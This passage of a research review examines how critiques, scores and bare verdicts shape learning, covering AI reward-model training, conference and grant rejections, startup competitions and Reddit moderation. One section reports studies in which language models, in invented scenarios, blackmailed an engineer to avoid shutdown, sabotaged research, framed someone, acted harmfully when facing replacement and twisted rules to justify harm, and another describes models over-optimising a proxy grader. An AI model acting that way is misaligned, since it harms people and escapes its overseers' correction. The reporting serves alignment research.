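3. The researchers update the proxy from this feedback, and training continues.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

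To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for research plans, but required on the order of 100,000 graded answers. They measured every other method by the share of that improvement it achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

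On the story task, recovering 80 percent of the gap means a rise of about 31 points.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on comments and scores, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
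| Training on comments and scores, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the grading instructions, a strong model read ten answers and how the expert and the proxy had graded each one, then wrote a guide to help the proxy grade more like the expert. Most of the benefit came in the first round. On research plans, the guides did no better than the original instructions.

Training the proxy worked much better, but it needed a large first batch of examples. With only a few, the proxy's agreement with the expert fell before it rose. The smallest successful run on stories began with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 at each update.

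### When the proxy's scores stop meaning anything

When the researchers never updated the proxy, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. The proxy's scores kept rising while the expert's scores for the same stories fell.

Ye and Benton give a rough formula for how one training step changes the expert's average score:

change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

Here η is the step size, and the advantage comes from the proxy's scores. The predicted change is positive when the two graders tend to agree on which answers to a prompt are better. But the formula predicted improvement in many cases where the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that it misses sudden breakdowns, such as stories that become incoherent or far too long.

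A proxy's agreement with the expert at the start of training also poorly predicts their agreement later. The researchers trained the story model from scratch against each of three successive versions of one proxy. All three versions agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. The second and third versions, which had also learned from feedback on later stories, recovered the whole gap, but the first did not.

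To see what the comments added, the researchers trained another proxy for the story task on scores alone. It had as much data as the best proxy, with 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the model then over-optimised against it within 200 steps.

Another proxy, trained on comments alone, graded each story using the expert's comments, then learned to produce the same grading without them, much as SDPO does with an error message. It recovered about 80 percent of the gap, as much as a proxy trained on both comments and scores, with less than a sixth of the data given to the scores-only proxy. The comments probably made the ranking of the stories clear enough for the training method, which depends only on which of several answers is better.

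The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scores-only proxy produced a number immediately while the others wrote out an assessment first. Some of its weakness may come from not reasoning before it scored. A better test would let a proxy reason in writing but train it only on whether its final scores matched the expert's.

The results also come from one or two runs per method, and only the story task compared comments with scores. A language model stood in for the expert throughout, and its comments may be more consistent than a person's and easier for another model to learn from. The same model also judged the results, so the recovered gap measures how well the stories met that model's criteria. Human readers might have judged them differently.

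### Many rules fit the same verdicts

Suppose an editor's decision depends only on whether a story is long or short, clichéd or fresh, and happy or sad. There are eight kinds of story, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds to accept. If the editor rejects a long, clichéd, sad story, the author learns the verdict on one kind, and 128 rules remain. If the editor adds "I reject anything clichéd", the author learns the verdict on four kinds, and 16 rules remain. Without that reason, the author would need verdicts on four different kinds of story to narrow the rules to 16.

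Real stories differ in far more than three ways, so even 20,000 scores fit a huge number of rules. A proxy might learn to reward vivid verbs because the better stories in its data happened to have them, and its scores for those stories would match the expert's. But a model in training soon starts writing stories unlike any the expert has scored, and the rules that fit the expert's scores give different results on these new stories. This would explain why the scores-only proxy kept failing so soon after each update, although Ye and Benton did not test the explanation.

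Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different rules from the same examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on a different set of invented documents about its values. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

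The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second expressed more pro-American views on politics and economics. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

### Good examples with and without reasons

Anthropic has tested whether giving reasons helps with more serious misbehaviour. In invented scenarios, its model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Across three such tests, it misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

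In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 responses.

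This experiment compares training examples with and without reasons, not verdicts with critiques, because nobody told the model what was wrong with its bad responses in either case. The new responses may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations, since the most effective instructions also told the model to be transparent and leave final decisions to people.

Kutasov and colleagues got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude reviewed a draft of each answer against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, then rewrote it. The misbehaviour rate was 19 percent without the rewrite and about 1 percent with it. Reviewing a draft against a written standard is closer to giving a critique, but the model was trained only on the rewritten answers.

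Li and colleagues ran a second test on models from another company. They put each model in charge of a firm's email and let it discover that the firm might replace it. Qwen2.5-32B acted harmfully 68 percent of the time. That rate fell to 5 percent after it trained on documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own survival and then on examples of good behaviour. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rate only to 48 percent. Qwen3-32B's rate was 54 percent at first, 7 percent with the documents and examples, and 14 percent with the examples alone. With enough of those examples, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

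Another experiment compared three versions of a document with the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained the reasons for them, and one that broke them into many detailed sub-rules. The explanations and the sub-rules both reduced harmful behaviour. With only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted a rule to justify doing harm 20 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent with sub-rules and 2 percent with explanations. An evaluator who can't give reasons may therefore still help by spelling out the rules in more detail.

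### The cost of critiques, and how they fail

Writing a useful critique of a research plan takes an expert far longer than clicking thumbs down, so developers often have a strong model write critiques instead. Wang and colleagues paid between $0.0016 and $0.0036 for each critique from GPT-4o.

A model's critiques can be wrong, and people may disagree about whether they are. Wang and colleagues asked three people to check 100 of their reward model's critiques for each task, along with the phrases it had marked. The people agreed with the model 94 percent of the time on code, 86 percent on summaries and 82 percent on open questions. The researchers attribute the lowest figure to greater disagreement among the people, though the figures measure only agreement with the model.

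A critique may also apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations with chatbots. By a model's estimate, only 48 percent of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A thumbs down from that user would mislead a developer more than the complaint, because the developer could not tell from it that the recipe was fine for most people.

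Even a correct and relevant critique may not lead to a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors, such as reversed cause and effect, into good answers and asked two models to improve the answers. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
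| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each increase in the detail of the feedback helped both models, especially the weaker one. Even when told how to fix an error, the weaker model failed to fix it in about one answer in five.

Developers can also fail to notice when a critique has improved an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied real conversations in which a model fixed the user's problem with feedback but failed without it. They asked a judge model to compare the two answers. It chose the corrected one only 34 percent of the time when Gemini had written the answers and 54 percent when Qwen had. Otherwise it chose the uncorrected answer or rated the two equal. Answers written without feedback tended to make more changes to style and fewer to substance, and the judge seems to have favoured style.

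The percentages for real conversations are uncertain because another model labeled which answers had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human check. That model was much more reliable on the answers with inserted errors, where the judge chose the corrected version 55 percent of the time for Gemini and 81 percent for Qwen. If a developer used this judge as a reward model, training would often fail to reward corrections that users had asked for.

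## What do researchers do after a rejection that explains nothing?

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) once randomly chose which of two kinds of rejection to send to authors whose papers it had turned down without outside review. Some received a generic letter with no specific reasons. Others received a tick-sheet, a standard form on which an editor had marked the main reasons. *Two Postal Surveys of Different Methods of Communicating Rejection to Authors* reports what the authors thought.

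Of 218 authors, 101 replied. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the review process or how likely they were to submit to the BMJ again. Even so, 62 percent wanted the journal to keep the tick-sheet. In a second survey, which 63 of 185 authors answered, respondents preferred the tick-sheet, and most who had received one understood why the journal had rejected their paper. But many questioned whether the comments were valid or useful for revising.

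The first survey was too small to rule out a real difference in satisfaction. If the replies were split equally between the two groups, each had about 50 people, which gives only an even chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point gap. More than half of the authors never replied, and they may have felt differently.

Both surveys also measured only attitudes, and an author may well like a form that doesn't help. Nobody compared the authors' next drafts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a tick-sheet leads to better papers.

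### Ten minutes per paper

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which judge thousands of papers in a few months. In 2020 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had more submissions than it could review properly, so it added an earlier round called the summary-reject phase. Bessiere, the programme chair, described how it went in *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* (January 2021).

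Seven to ten senior reviewers each spent five to ten minutes on a paper and voted on whether it deserved a full review. An area chair, responsible for about 52 papers, then decided based on the votes alone or after looking at the paper too. Nearly all the papers that passed went to four reviewers in the usual way.

IJCAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* told senior reviewers to read the abstract first and, if in doubt, jump to the conclusion, because they would not have time to check theorems or tables of results. The average reviewer had 38 papers, or three to six hours of work. Grounds for a "no" vote included bad writing, a lack of novelty and a missing evaluation. Reviewers did not need to be sure a paper was weak, since several others would also vote on it.

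The conference rejected 2,191 of 4,804 papers in this phase, or 46 percent, according to Bessiere's preface to the conference proceedings (2020).

Under IJCAI's call for papers, authors who submitted had accepted that they might receive a summary rejection "without any written review", and that they could not appeal. The organisers strongly recommended that reviewers add a sentence explaining their vote, but this was meant to help the area chair with borderline cases.

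Julian Togelius of New York University voted in the phase as a senior reviewer and found it very hard to judge papers outside his own area. "The choice becomes almost random," he wrote, as quoted in Synced's *IJCAI – PRICAI 2020*, a news report from that April. The phase also eliminated three papers by him and his team, which he considered some of his best recent work.

### A second chance for 100 papers

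As an experiment, Bessiere also chose 100 of the summarily rejected papers at random and sent them to full review, with a different senior reviewer and a different area chair in charge. Eight of the 100 were accepted.

The conference accepted 23.6 percent of the papers that passed the first phase and went to full review, about three times the rate for Bessiere's 100. The overall acceptance rate of 12.5 percent makes the gap look smaller because it includes more than 2,000 papers rejected without a full review.

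If the 100 papers were typical, full review would have accepted about 16 percent of all papers, but only 8 percent of those summarily rejected. A summary rejection was therefore real evidence against a paper, but far from proof that the paper was bad. The sample is small, so the true rate for summarily rejected papers could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent.

By the same estimate, the first phase rejected about 180 papers that full review would have accepted, while 583 passed it and got in. Decisions made after full review can also be wrong. Bessiere read the reviews of the eight papers and found only two that looked like good papers wrongly rejected. He thought two others had got in despite poor reviews, and the remaining four were borderline or their outcome depended on what a reviewer chose to look at.

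The votes contained a good deal that the verdict left out. In the table, "for" means for a full review.

| Senior reviewers | Area chair | Papers | Fully reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half for | For | 2,442 | 2,442 | 582 (23.8%) |
| Less than half for | For | 24 | 24 | 1 (4.2%) |
| At least half for | Against | 1,109 | 42 | 4 (9.5%) |
| Less than half for | Against | 1,159 | 58 | 4 (6.9%) |

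Nearly half of the papers marked for summary rejection had the support of at least half of their voters. An author who knew their paper had this much support would probably have tried another conference quickly, while one who knew their paper got no votes might have started again. Both received the same bare rejection, so neither could tell how much support their paper had.

The votes were also a fairly good guide to quality as judged by full review. When Bessiere grouped the fully reviewed papers by their share of "yes" votes, the groups with more support almost always had higher acceptance rates. Since the votes already existed, sending authors the count would have taken reviewers no extra time. According to IJCAI (2021), authors whose papers were summarily rejected from the next year's conference could see the votes, the reasons that reviewers had ticked and any brief comments.

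The reasons may have been less useful than the count. Bessiere noticed that "lack of novelty" and "too incremental" came up far more often in the quick votes than in full reviews, while technical weaknesses came up less often. A reviewer can form an impression of novelty from an abstract, but finding a flaw in a proof takes longer, so the reasons given after a ten-minute reading tend to be the faults that are easiest to see.

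The reasons given for a rejection can also be wrong. One area chair rejected a paper because it lacked an evaluation. The four people who later reviewed it in full did not mention this, and gave it one "accept" and three "weak accepts". If the authors had received only the area chair's reason, they might have spent months on experiments that none of the four reviewers asked for.

### The same boxes for everyone

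A few months later, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tried something similar. It received 9,467 full submissions in 2020 and desk-rejected 11 percent of them, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). After a light read, area chairs picked out papers they thought had no chance of acceptance, and more senior chairs checked their choices.

Unlike IJCAI, NeurIPS promised to give reasons. Its *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) asked area chairs for "a light motivation" that the conference would share with authors. In practice, area chairs ticked one-sentence reasons on a form, and those who wanted to say more had to choose "other reasons" further down the list.

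Lingxi Xie, a researcher at Huawei, had his favorite paper of the year rejected. He told the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2020) that his rejection note was identical to those other researchers had shown him. It gave two reasons. One was that the paper added little to earlier work, for example because the method was incremental, the gains were small or the theory was a variation on known results. The other was that the evidence was too thin or important comparisons were missing. These reasons cover at least five possible faults, and nothing in the note was specific to Xie's paper. When he complained, he received another template reply.

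Some area chairs wrote their own explanations, so not everyone can have received the same note. Sinead Williamson of the University of Texas at Austin, an area chair, said she had filled all the available space for the two papers she desk-rejected. She had also received a ticked box for a paper of her own. "I want to improve the paper," she wrote, in a comment quoted in Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020). Aurelien Lucchi, another area chair, suggested making the written explanation compulsory and allowing more words.

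In principle, an author can learn more from a ticked box than from a verdict. If a form lists seven reasons and editors use them equally often, a single tick carries about 2.8 bits of information. But if editors tick the same box for nine papers in ten, that tick carries only 0.15 bits, because the author could have guessed it. "Incremental" may be such a box. The label also gives the type of fault but not its location, and knowing the location helped most with the combination lock.

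The organisers of the next NeurIPS stopped desk-rejecting papers for quality and desk-rejected only those that broke the submission rules. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote on the conference blog that, according to an experiment, roughly 6 percent of the desk-rejected papers (about 60) would have been accepted after full review. They also thought that desk rejection had taken up too much of the area chairs' time.

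### Sending the same paper somewhere else

Leora Dahan Katz, a philosopher of law, argues that rejections without comments encourage authors to resubmit their papers unchanged, because they can't tell whether the paper was bad or just wrong for the journal. In *Improving peer review*, a letter on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, she proposes that editors tick one of twelve basic reasons, much as the BMJ's editors did.

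Resubmitting an unchanged paper can make sense, since one noisy rejection is weak evidence. Bessiere's 100 papers went back unchanged to the same conference in the same year, and eight got in. An author with several conferences to choose from could reasonably prefer a few more tries at those odds to months of revision without knowing what to fix.

But a lack of comments can't be the only reason authors resubmit papers unchanged, because they also do it when they have plenty of comments to work with. In a second report on IJCAI 2020, its programme chair complains that a large proportion of papers go from one conference to the next without addressing anything in the earlier reviews, though he gives no figure. A study of papers submitted to the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* found that very few changed substantially between first submission and eventual publication, according to *Rejection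 improves eventual impact of manuscripts*, a 2012 news report in *Nature*. Neither source compares papers rejected with comments and papers rejected without them, so Katz's claim remains plausible but untested.

IJCAI tried to make authors use the reviews from earlier rejections. Anyone resubmitting a paper rejected by one of four other recent conferences had to attach the old version, the full reviews and a letter explaining what had changed. Reviewers accepted 15.8 percent of the declared resubmissions and 10.7 percent of the other papers.

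This is the most direct evidence that authors who respond to comments do better, but the reviewers could see the letter and the old reviews. Some were so pleased that a paper had addressed the comments that they judged it on that alone. The higher acceptance rate may therefore overstate how much the papers had improved.

The authors also chose whether to take part, and many with a recent rejection probably stayed out because they saw that they could not revise in time. IJCAI received 6,814 abstracts but only 5,147 full papers, a drop of 24 percent, and the chair thinks the new rule was probably responsible. Some drop is normal, though. The drop at NeurIPS was 22 percent in the same year, although NeurIPS also asked for an account of what had changed.

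Authors also have a reason not to disclose earlier rejections. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a small study in which inexperienced reviewers gave lower scores to papers labelled as resubmissions. The COLT 2019 conference shared reviews from an earlier submission and found no sign of such a bias, but it did not run a randomised experiment. NeurIPS planned to test for this bias in 2021 by showing reviewers the resubmission history of only a random subset of papers.

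### Why resubmitted papers are cited more

Journals don't know where a manuscript was submitted before, or where it goes after they reject it. The ecologist Vincent Calcagno, who had once had a paper rejected six or seven times in a row, decided to find out. He and his colleagues emailed corresponding authors about more than 200,000 biology articles from 2006 to 2008, asking whether the journal that published each article was the first they had tried and, if not, which one came before. *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (2012) reports the results, which cover the submission histories of about 80,000 articles in 923 journals.

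In Calcagno (2012), about 75 percent of the articles had appeared in the first journal their authors tried. The rest had more citations on average than first-choice papers in the same journal and year, and were about 15 percent less likely to have one citation or none. Calcagno calls this a possible "benefit of rejection" and thinks the simplest explanation is that reviews and extra time improved the papers.

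The cycle of rejection and resubmission brings a small benefit, which Brembs (2013), in *the cost of the rejection resubmission cycle*, puts at about 0.1 citations per paper. He also points out that a paper can't collect citations while its authors are sending it from journal to journal, so the delay itself loses citations.

The apparent improvement in rejected papers may not come from the reviews. The survey covered only published papers, so it missed every paper that researchers abandoned after a rejection. Suppose a journal rejects five good papers and five weak ones, and researchers give up on four of the weak ones. Five of the six remaining papers are good, so the average quality has risen even though nobody has changed a word. Several readers made this objection under the *Nature* report.

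Ambition could have a similar effect. Authors who think highly of a paper tend to try a famous journal first, so a modest journal may get its best papers after a famous one has rejected them. This can't be the full explanation, because Calcagno and colleagues found the same advantage in papers that had moved to a journal with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. But those papers are unusual too, since their authors were confident enough to aim higher after a rejection.

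Readers also suggested that a rejected paper might have found a journal whose readers cared more about its topic, or that it might have been controversial, so that the argument with the reviewers continued in print. Calcagno's preferred explanation was that reviews had improved the papers. The *Angewandte Chemie* result counts against this, because the papers it covers hardly changed, although chemists may revise less than biologists do.

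The survey didn't cover whether each rejection came with reviews or how long the authors spent revising, so it can't separate the effect of comments from the effect of time. Comparing desk-rejected papers with papers rejected after review wouldn't solve this, because editors tend to desk-reject the weaker ones. A good test would give reasons to some rejected authors, chosen at random, and not to others, then have independent readers judge the next version. The BMJ has done only the first of these steps.

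### Founders who learned their rank

Better evidence on minimal feedback comes from new venture competitions, where founders of young companies present their plans to judges. Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied 87 of these competitions in the United States, with 4,328 companies. In 53 of them, the losers learned only that they had lost, apart from some unstructured comments. In the other 34, each company also received a private email with its rank, overall and on criteria such as team and technology.

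Howell therefore compared getting little more than a verdict with getting a score. The competitions did not advertise the ranks, so founders who wanted feedback could not choose the competitions that gave it. The judges did not know about the emails either.

Low-ranked companies are more likely to fail whether or not they know their rank, so Howell looked at gaps in survival. She divided the losers in each competition into a higher and a lower half and calculated

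effect = (lower half − higher half, when told) − (lower half − higher half, when not told)

Companies ranked in the lower half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to survive than those in the higher half when founders did not know their rank, and 14.8 points less likely when they did. The 8.6-point difference is the effect of learning about a low rank. Since 66 percent of the losing companies eventually closed, this amounts to about 13 percent more closures, and Howell's 2021 published version gives the same figure.

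Howell counted a company as surviving if at least one person other than the founder listed it as an employer on LinkedIn in August 2016. Most of the extra closures came within six months of the competition. The ranks weren't assigned at random, so she checked the result in several ways. Matching similar companies across the two groups gave effects of 5.6 and 7.6 points. One competition, the Cleantech Open, sent out ranks only in 2011, and the effect there was 11 to 13 points.

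Founders seem to have treated the rank as noisy evidence, much as an author should treat a rejection. They reacted far more strongly when many judges had scored them, and less strongly when the judges had disagreed, although they never saw individual scores. Learning that they had nearly won encouraged founders to continue at least as much as a very low rank encouraged others to stop.

Few of them also seem to have been wrong to stop. A higher rank predicted more investment and more employees later, even in competitions that kept ranks secret. Of the lower-ranked losers who never learned their rank, 3.2 percent later sold their companies, apparently all in minor deals, and none took a company public. Howell estimates that 137 more of these founders would have closed their companies if they had known their rank.

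The experiment is good evidence that a single number can change what people do after a rejection, but it doesn't show that the number helps anyone improve. Howell measured whether founders carried on and found no sign that ranks affected how much money they raised afterward.

Researchers might respond less strongly than founders. A founder who carries on gives up a salary and perhaps several years, whereas an author with a finished paper can send it to another journal in an afternoon. A paper rejected by one journal because of its topic can also do well at the next, while a poor business plan hurts a company in every competition. Grant applicants are probably more like founders, because they have not yet done the work and can still choose a different project.

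Still, the result suggests that authors might have used the IJCAI votes to decide what to do next, dropping or rebuilding a paper with no support and persisting with one that had narrowly missed. The result also makes the selection explanation for Calcagno's citations more believable. If information about quality leads the weakest to give up, the average quality of the remaining work will rise even if no piece of work improves.

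### Shorter explanations for grant applicants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of research outside medicine, cut back its reviewing in December 2025. It had just been through a 43-day government shutdown, had lost many of its staff and had a backlog of unreviewed proposals. A staff memorandum of 1 December, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), set out these changes:

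| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per proposal | At least three, with written justification for fewer | At least two, one of which may come from NSF staff |
| Low-scoring proposals | Officers could decline them without panel discussion, but practice varied | NSF strongly encourages officers to do so |
| Panel members' requests to discuss such a proposal | Allowed | No longer allowed |
| Panel's written summary | No general limit of this kind | Usually three to five sentences |

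Officers can also now fund a proposal without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it well enough. NSF's public notice, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), confirms the two-reviewer minimum and adds that a proposal can now be returned unreviewed if it lacks "sufficient content to permit effective merit review".

Applicants still get more than a verdict. NSF normally sends them the individual reviews, and under the memorandum, panels should not repeat what those reviews cover. The panel summary is supposed to give the "critical justification" for the recommendation, including any significant disagreement. A five-sentence summary that identifies the decisive objection could easily be more useful than two pages giving every objection equal weight.

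An applicant may lose more when there is no panel discussion at all. Two reviews might contain eight criticisms, some contradictory. Without a panel summary, the applicant may be unable to tell which ones mattered and could spend a year fixing the wrong ones. NSF's biology directorate seems to have kept discussion for the cases that need it most. It uses panels when a proposal's scores vary, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies.

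On 17 December the National Science Board, which governs NSF, published a report recommending that reviews go into more detail, particularly on a project's benefits to society. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, notes in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that this conflicts with the shorter summaries. The rules may change again, since NSF (2026) has asked for public comments on a draft that would replace its whole guide for applicants.

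So far the arguments on both sides are about workload and fairness. Neither the memorandum nor the notice gives evidence on whether applicants write better proposals after reading a longer summary.

### Guessing at a hidden rule

NSF's fellowships for graduate students provided a harsher example in early 2026. About 12,000 people apply each year. That winter, at least dozens of them got their applications back unreviewed with a form email, which Eos, a science magazine, obtained. It stated that the proposed research "does not meet NSF GRFP eligibility requirements" and that applicants must choose an eligible field. (GRFP is the fellowship's name.)

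The applicants thought they had done that, because they had picked a field from the menu on the application form. A student of Karolina Heyduk, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut, proposed to study photosynthesis in bromeliads, a family of tropical plants. Heyduk told Eos that the topic was clearly eligible and had no connection with agriculture, health or policy, and that she had no idea why NSF had returned the application. When some applicants appealed, NSF replied that it had thoroughly screened their applications and would not consider them further.

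The email names a ground, as the MediaOne order did, but is similarly unhelpful. It states that the research falls outside the eligible fields, but not which part of the proposal made it ineligible. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Returning Fellowship Applications With Little Explanation* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many applications NSF had sent back, so applicants could not judge how unusual the decision was.

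Applicants on Reddit tried to guess why their applications had been returned. In March 2025 the *New York Times* had compiled a list of words that the Trump administration wanted agencies to avoid or limit, and the applicants searched their own text for similar ones. One had written "underrepresented" in a personal statement, as part of the name of a programme they had attended. Others, who worked with rats, suspected "ethanol", and another, who was studying bears, blamed "black".

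Eos did not establish whether NSF had screened for words. Each guess fits the applicant's own rejection, but so do many other explanations, such as a strict reading of the rules on health research or a screener's careless mistake. An applicant who believes the wrong explanation may remove harmless words from the next proposal and leave the real problem in place. If that proposal then goes to review, the applicant will probably conclude that the words caused the first rejection, even if the new proposal got through only because a different person screened it.

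## What do people and companies learn when a regulator or platform refuses them?

Much of the data on what people do after an unexplained rejection comes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and remove posts that break its rules. They removed more than 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026).

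The site doesn't automatically tell users when their posts are removed, and they can still see the posts on their own profile pages. Some moderators send an explanation, but many don't. A user may therefore not even learn of the rejection, because a removed post looks to them much like one that nobody answered.

### What authors know about a removal

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users within hours of a removal. Every day for a week, they sampled recent posts, waited at least three hours for moderators to act, and wrote to the users whose posts had been removed. About 8 percent replied, leaving 907 usable responses.

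Of these authors, 42 percent hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers wrote to them. Only 40 percent said moderators had given an explanation. Sixty percent considered the removal unfair and 24 percent fair. In answers to open questions, 37 percent were unclear about why their post had been removed, and many wrote some version of "I have no idea what I did wrong". Only 3 percent said they better understood how to post successfully.

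Annoyed people may have been more willing to reply, so these figures could exaggerate the confusion. The researchers also didn't judge whether each removal was justified.

People who were told why their post was removed were more likely to think the removal fair, and slightly more likely to say they would post again. About two thirds of them learned something new from the explanation. It made no difference whether the explanation seemed to come from a person or a bot, possibly because human moderators often paste in ready-made text.

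Users who had read the subreddit's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal of their post was fair, while those who found the rules clear were more likely to. Some had checked the rules carefully and still lost the post. The rules were their only guidance, so without an explanation they couldn't tell whether they had misread a rule or the moderator had misread the post.

### Explained and unexplained removals

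While the survey measured attitudes, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied behaviour in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They identified the removals that came with an explanation and linked them to what the users did next. They used regression models to estimate how much an explanation changed the odds of a later removal, adjusting for other measured differences.

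Users who received explanations for a removed post had lower odds of later removals, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) reports that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards. Some may have learned the rules and others may have given up, so the lower odds of removal could overstate how many learned.

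A more basic problem is that moderators choose whom to explain things to. Suppose moderators remove posts by 50 newcomers, who each have a 20 percent chance of breaking a rule again, and by 50 spammers, who each have a 60 percent chance. The newcomers seem more worth the trouble, so the moderators explain the removal to 40 of them but to only 10 of the spammers. Even if nobody reads the explanations, 28 percent of the people who got one will break a rule again, compared with 52 percent of the people who didn't.

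Regression can correct for this if the researchers have a good measure of who is a spammer, such as a record of past removals, but not for something that only the moderator noticed. The kind of mistake also matters, because a missing tag is easy to explain and to avoid next time, unlike a vaguely unpleasant post.

Subreddits also differ in whether they explain removals. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha had planned to include r/politics and r/technology, but found that neither had given explanations, though both had millions of members and many moderators. A subreddit whose moderators have time to write explanations may well have clearer rules and more patient members, which could reduce removals even without explanations.

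The 2019 result is still useful because it comes from many communities and agrees with what one would expect. But it is better evidence that authors who received explanations went on to behave better than that the explanations changed their behavior.

It is also unclear how detailed an explanation has to be. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online thread about the study, people who run or build discussion forums debated what to change. One suggested giving reasons that an author could act on, even if moderators only picked them from a menu. Another pointed out that their software already named the type of complaint: off topic, inappropriate, spam or other. Someone replied that "inappropriate" needed a lot more structure, because an author who thought a post was fine would still think so. NeurIPS authors found the same weakness in the ticked boxes on their desk rejections.

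### People may simply calm down

People whose posts are removed without explanation might behave better afterwards for reasons unrelated to the removal. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Users broke the rules less often after a removal. But their rate of violations had been rising until then, so they may have been getting angrier and then cooled off.

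The researchers separated the two explanations by using the delay before moderators act, which was more than two hours in about 40 percent of cases. Suppose two users each break a rule, and moderators remove the first user's comment after two hours and the second's after three. At the two-hour mark, both have had the same time to calm down, but only the first has had a comment removed. If the first user's behaviour then improves and the second's doesn't, the removal probably caused the improvement.

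The researchers found 775 such pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the thread where the violation happened. In both sets, the removal lowered the rate of violations in the next comment. The researchers found no proof that removal reduced swearing or made people more persuasive, although a simple before-and-after comparison had shown less swearing.

This is stronger evidence than a regression, but for a narrower claim. The method works only for people who kept commenting before the removal, and these people broke the rules more than most. It covers only the next comment. Since ChangeMyView's moderators usually replied to the comment they removed, it also can't separate the effect of the removal from that of the reply.

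A newer study, Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Balancing Acts*, covers about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in users whose posts moderators removed with the change over the same period in users whose posts stayed up. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their later posts received more upvotes from other users. The effects were larger after repeated removals. Alsup reports that they were also larger when the user received an explanation or guidelines.

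The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if moderators had removed nothing. The ChangeMyView data suggest that people tend to lose a post at their worst moment, which makes this assumption doubtful. The effect was larger among people who got explanations, but the moderators chose who got one, which was also the weakness of the 2019 result. More upvotes may also mean that users switched to safer or more popular material.

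### Telling the author, or not

Facebook's automatic moderation allows a cleaner comparison between authors who find out about a decision and authors who don't. A classifier scores how likely each comment is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, so other people see them only if they change a setting. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns their authors, and it may suspend those who have recently broken the rules.

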